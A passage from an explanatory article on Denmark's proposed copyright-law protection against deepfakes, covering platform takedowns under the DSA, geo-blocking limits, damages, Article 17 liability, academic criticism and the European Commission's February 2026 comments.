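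The nurse can also complain to the Danish supervisor. Instagram's European headquarters are in Dublin, so the Danish supervisor would pass her complaint to its Irish counterpart. The European Commission shares responsibility for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators mostly look for systematic failures. They can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but none of the money would go to the nurse. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading blue ticks, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not ignored notices.

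Her last option is to sue the uploader, if she can find out who it is, or to ask a court for an injunction against Instagram. The DSA lets national courts order a platform to end an infringement even when the platform is not liable.

Data protection law may also become more useful against platforms. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) discusses *Russmedia*, a December 2025 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice held that hosting services cannot use their liability exemption to avoid their obligations under the General Data Protection Regulation. The case concerned a fake advert on a Romanian online marketplace that presented a woman as offering sexual services. A recognisable deepfake will usually be personal data, so the nurse could cite both data protection law and copyright law in her notice. If courts apply *Russmedia* broadly to social media, Section 73a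 will add less than its supporters expect.

### No deadline, no monitoring and no penalties

Stampe wants platforms to act quickly, but the notified draft sets no deadline. The American Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, after a valid request. Denmark probably could not copy that rule, because the DSA harmonises platforms' duties across the EU and leaves member states little room to add their own.

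The DSA also bars member states from making platforms monitor everything their users post, so the nurse might have to report every repost separately. A court could help her, because the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that national courts may order a platform to remove identical copies of an unlawful post.

The lack of criminal penalties, on the other hand, was Denmark's own choice. Without such penalties, the police would have no reason to trace an anonymous uploader for a breach of Section 73a alone, so the nurse could get the video removed and still not know whom to sue.

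### Why removal may stop at the border

*The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, Karttunen's briefing for the European Parliament's research service, notes that the rules would apply only in Denmark, through geo-blocking by very large platforms and search engines. A platform that geo-blocks a video estimates where each user is, usually from their internet address, and hides the video from those in Denmark. The nurse's friend in Malmö could still watch it, and so could a Dane with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

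This matters less for the nurse than for an internationally known actor, since most people who understand a Danish-language fake live in Denmark. Instagram might also delete the video everywhere for breaching its own rules. The 2019 judgment allows worldwide removal orders, but a Danish judge would have to consider international law. The judge might hesitate to enforce abroad a right that most other countries do not recognise.

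Section 73a also protects foreign nationals. A Swede could have a deepfake of herself blocked for viewers in Denmark while it remained available in Sweden.

### Compensation and court orders

A person who relies on Section 73a would have to claim compensation under Denmark's general rules on damages. These normally require the victim to show that the other person was at fault and caused a loss. If the nurse lost her job over the video, she could claim her lost earnings. Someone who was only humiliated would have to seek compensation for the violation itself, for which Danish courts usually award modest sums. The fault requirement also means that a person who posted a fake, honestly believing it was real, might have to take it down but not owe any compensation.

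Performers would have a better claim. *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, as the ministry notified it, adds Section 65a to the provisions covered by Section 83 of the Act, which entitles a rightsholder to reasonable payment for the use and compensation for further damage. If a company used a clone of David Bateson to act out a scene, he could ask for roughly what he would have charged, even if he had not lost any other work. The nurse has no usual fee for appearing in videos. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) identifies this lack of accepted standards for valuing a person's voice and image as a general weakness of existing personality rights, and Section 73a does not remove it.

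Section 84 lets courts order infringing copies recalled, destroyed or handed over, remedies that suit physical copies such as pirated CDs better than online videos. The notified draft extends the section to both kinds of imitation. It also lets a court order that an imitation "is removed from the medium on which it is made available". *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, an article by the law firm Lindahl about an earlier draft, describes this as removal from the digital medium.

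The section does not make clear whether a "medium" includes a hosting service such as Instagram. Some commentary suggests that it does not, in which case a court could use Section 84 against the uploader but not the platform. A reading that includes hosting services seems more natural, because the ministry's introduction to *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* specifically mentions removing imitations from social media, and hosting services include social media, as Baneke and colleagues explain. Victims could seek an ordinary injunction under either reading. The 2026 bill may use different words.

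### The ministry's reasons and Hugenholtz's criticism

The ministry gives two reasons for putting Section 73a in the Copyright Act. It says the general protection is closely related to the performers' protection, and that the Act already regulates much of the material people use to make deepfakes, such as photographs and recordings.

The first reason is reasonable for singers and actors but barely explains why the nurse's claim belongs in copyright law. The second is even weaker because, as Karttunen points out, the target of a deepfake is unlikely to own the copyright in the source material, so the Act mostly regulates that material for someone else's benefit.

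Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch professor of copyright law, criticised the Danish and Dutch proposals in August 2025 in a Kluwer Copyright Blog post whose title called them the "right idea" in the "wrong legal framework". In a written question, the Danish parliament's culture committee asked Engel-Schmidt to respond (Kulturudvalget, *Spørgsmål 26*, 2025). The committee described an apparent paradox, in that copyright traditionally helps people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, while the Danish plan is meant to stop people from sharing something.

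According to Verfassungsblog, Hugenholtz considers personality rights the better tool against deepfake pornography. He thinks transparency rules such as those in the EU's AI Act may be enough for misinformation, which mainly harms the public.

The parliament's entry for the question, dated 14 October 2025, contains no reply from the minister. The closest thing to an answer is the explanatory notes that Denmark sent to the Commission about two weeks later, but the two reasons in them do not resolve the paradox.

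Hugenholtz slightly overstates the contrast, because authors also use copyright to refuse permission, sometimes for reasons unrelated to money. But the drafting supports his main point. The ministry had to exclude Section 73a from collective licensing and from the Act's criminal penalties. Section 73a still relies on the Act mostly for its definition of making something public, two exceptions for news reporting and the court orders in Section 84. The Folketing could have put all of that in a short separate law, and platforms would have had the same duties under the DSA.

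### Article 17 and the responsibility of platforms

The culture committee also asked why the minister had linked the new rights to Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. That article covers services such as YouTube that store large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by users and profit from organising it. These services are directly responsible for infringing uploads unless they have made best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. They must also act quickly on notices and try to stop the same work from reappearing.

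This is much stricter than the DSA. Denmark implemented Article 17 in Section 52c of the Copyright Act, and the notified draft applies Sections 50 to 57 to imitations of performances. Section 73a does not refer to those sections. A singer might therefore be able to demand that YouTube block new uploads of a cloned song, while the nurse would have to keep sending notices.

It is not clear how well this would work. Platforms usually comply with Article 17 by comparing uploads with a reference file from the rightsholder. If someone clones a singer's voice for a song she never recorded, there is no original recording to compare it with. The platform would need a system that could recognise her voice and distinguish the clone from her real recordings and from lawful parodies.

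### Could people sell the rights to their own likeness?

Continental European law has traditionally treated voice and image as part of the person. People can use their rights over them to defend themselves but cannot transfer those rights. According to Verfassungsblog, the Danish plan departs from this tradition because it could let people transfer these rights and exploit them commercially.

For ordinary people, the danger seems limited. The notified draft allows the parties to transfer consent and the right to keep using an imitation, but it has no provision for a person to sell all their protection under Section 73a. A person can also withdraw consent for future publication.

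Performers have more reason to worry, because the draft applies copyright law's general rules on transfer to them. These rules let an author assign rights in whole or in part. A record company could require a new singer to assign control over imitations of her performances in her first contract. She would keep some moral rights, which protect her against degrading uses. But if she had little bargaining power, the new right could strengthen the company's control over her voice.

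There is also a case for letting performers trade these rights. Verfassungsblog points out that companies already license voices and faces by contract, and that mainly defensive rights fit this market poorly. It supports an intellectual property right for performers, but only with moral rights at least as strong as those in continental copyright law. For deepfake pornography, it prefers personality rights, which makes sense because victims have no use for a licensing system.

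Justitia, the think tank that criticised the satire clause, would rather use criminal law. One advantage of that approach, often overlooked in the debate, is that a court that convicts someone of identity misuse or defamation can also order them to delete the material. If they no longer have access to it, the court can order whoever does to delete it.

Criminal law is well suited to dealing with someone who deliberately humiliates another person, but much less suited to getting a video removed from thousands of accounts, many of whose owners think it is real. Victims normally have to bring identity-misuse cases themselves, although prosecutors can sometimes act at their request. The Folketing could sensibly use both criminal and copyright law, and the ministry intends Section 73a to supplement the Criminal Code.

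### Is it copyright over your own face?

Section 73a does not give people copyright in their own faces. Copyright protects original works that people create, and nobody creates their own face in that sense. Copyright in a person's face would presumably also let them control genuine photographs of it, which Section 73a does not affect. Karttunen notes that the Danish authorities do not intend to give citizens a new copyright.

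Section 65a is a neighbouring right, meaning a right in copyright law that protects something other than an author's work. Section 73a is better described as a personality right placed in the Copyright Act. The ministry calls it a statutory supplement to the unwritten principles on personality rights. It would sit outside the part of the Act on neighbouring rights, close to rules against confusing titles and false signatures on works of art. The notified draft also adds "etc." to the Act's title.

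Coverage of the 2026 bill still confuses personality rights with IP rights. World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* refers to "automatic IP rights" just below its headline. This matters because readers who think they own their likeness may expect licence fees or control over real photos, neither of which the general protection provides.

### The Commission's reply

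The European Commission commented on the notified draft on 3 February 2026. It raised several concerns, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Denmark*, a summary of the reply:

- the scope of the new performers' right, and how it fits with performers' existing EU rights over copying and communication to the public
- the term of 50 years after a performer's death
- the extension of the special liability rules for content-sharing platforms
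- differences between the draft and the AI Act's rules on deepfakes

The first three concern the performers' protection or its link to Article 17, which suggests that borrowing so much copyright law created problems that a simpler rule could have avoided. The ministry says that no EU directive regulates imitation of performances. But it may be difficult to separate an imitation from the recordings used to make it, and EU law already regulates copying those recordings.

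The fourth concern could change the general protection much more. The Commission wrote that a label required by the AI Act should not affect whether an imitation resembles someone, falsely appears authentic or is likely to cause confusion. The ministry had taken almost the opposite view in its notes, which say that a clear label normally keeps a deepfake outside Section 73a. If Denmark followed the Commission, victims could object to many labelled fakes, as the Danish Rights Alliance wants.

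The Commission made its comments under Article 5(2) of the EU directive on technical rules. Denmark has to take such comments into account as far as possible, but they do not block the law. Despite the Commission's doubts, Stampe kept the performers' protection in the 2026 bill, according to B.T. The newspaper's short report does not cover the length of protection, labels or platform liability, and any of these could have changed since the notified draft.

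### Denmark's campaign in the EU

From July to December 2025 Denmark chaired the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers meet, and it used that position to promote its plan. Ministers from every member state except Hungary, and from five other European countries, signed a declaration on culture, media and democracy. One of its principles is that citizens need protection against digital replicas of their personal characteristics made without consent. The declaration does not commit signatories to using copyright law. When the presidency asked governments about likeness rights in a questionnaire, several replied that the problems with deepfakes extend beyond copyright, according to Karttunen.

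The Danish culture minister said that Ireland had announced plans to follow the Danish rules. Rosemarijn Dral, a member of the Dutch parliament, has made a similar proposal. Visser (2026), in *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes*, traces it to an article published in October 2024, eight months before the nine Danish parties reached their agreement, so the idea did not come from Denmark.

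On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a report on generative AI and copyright by the German member Axel Voss, according to AI Law Wiki's *News EU JURI Generative AI Copyright Report 2026*. The report is not binding and mainly addresses the use of copyrighted works to train AI. The Commission also has to review the 2019 copyright directive, in June 2026 at the earliest. Karttunen suggests that the EU may need a new category of illegal content that applies in every member state. Such a category would let the nurse have her video removed in Malmö as well as in Odense, but neither the ministers' declaration nor Parliament's report creates one.
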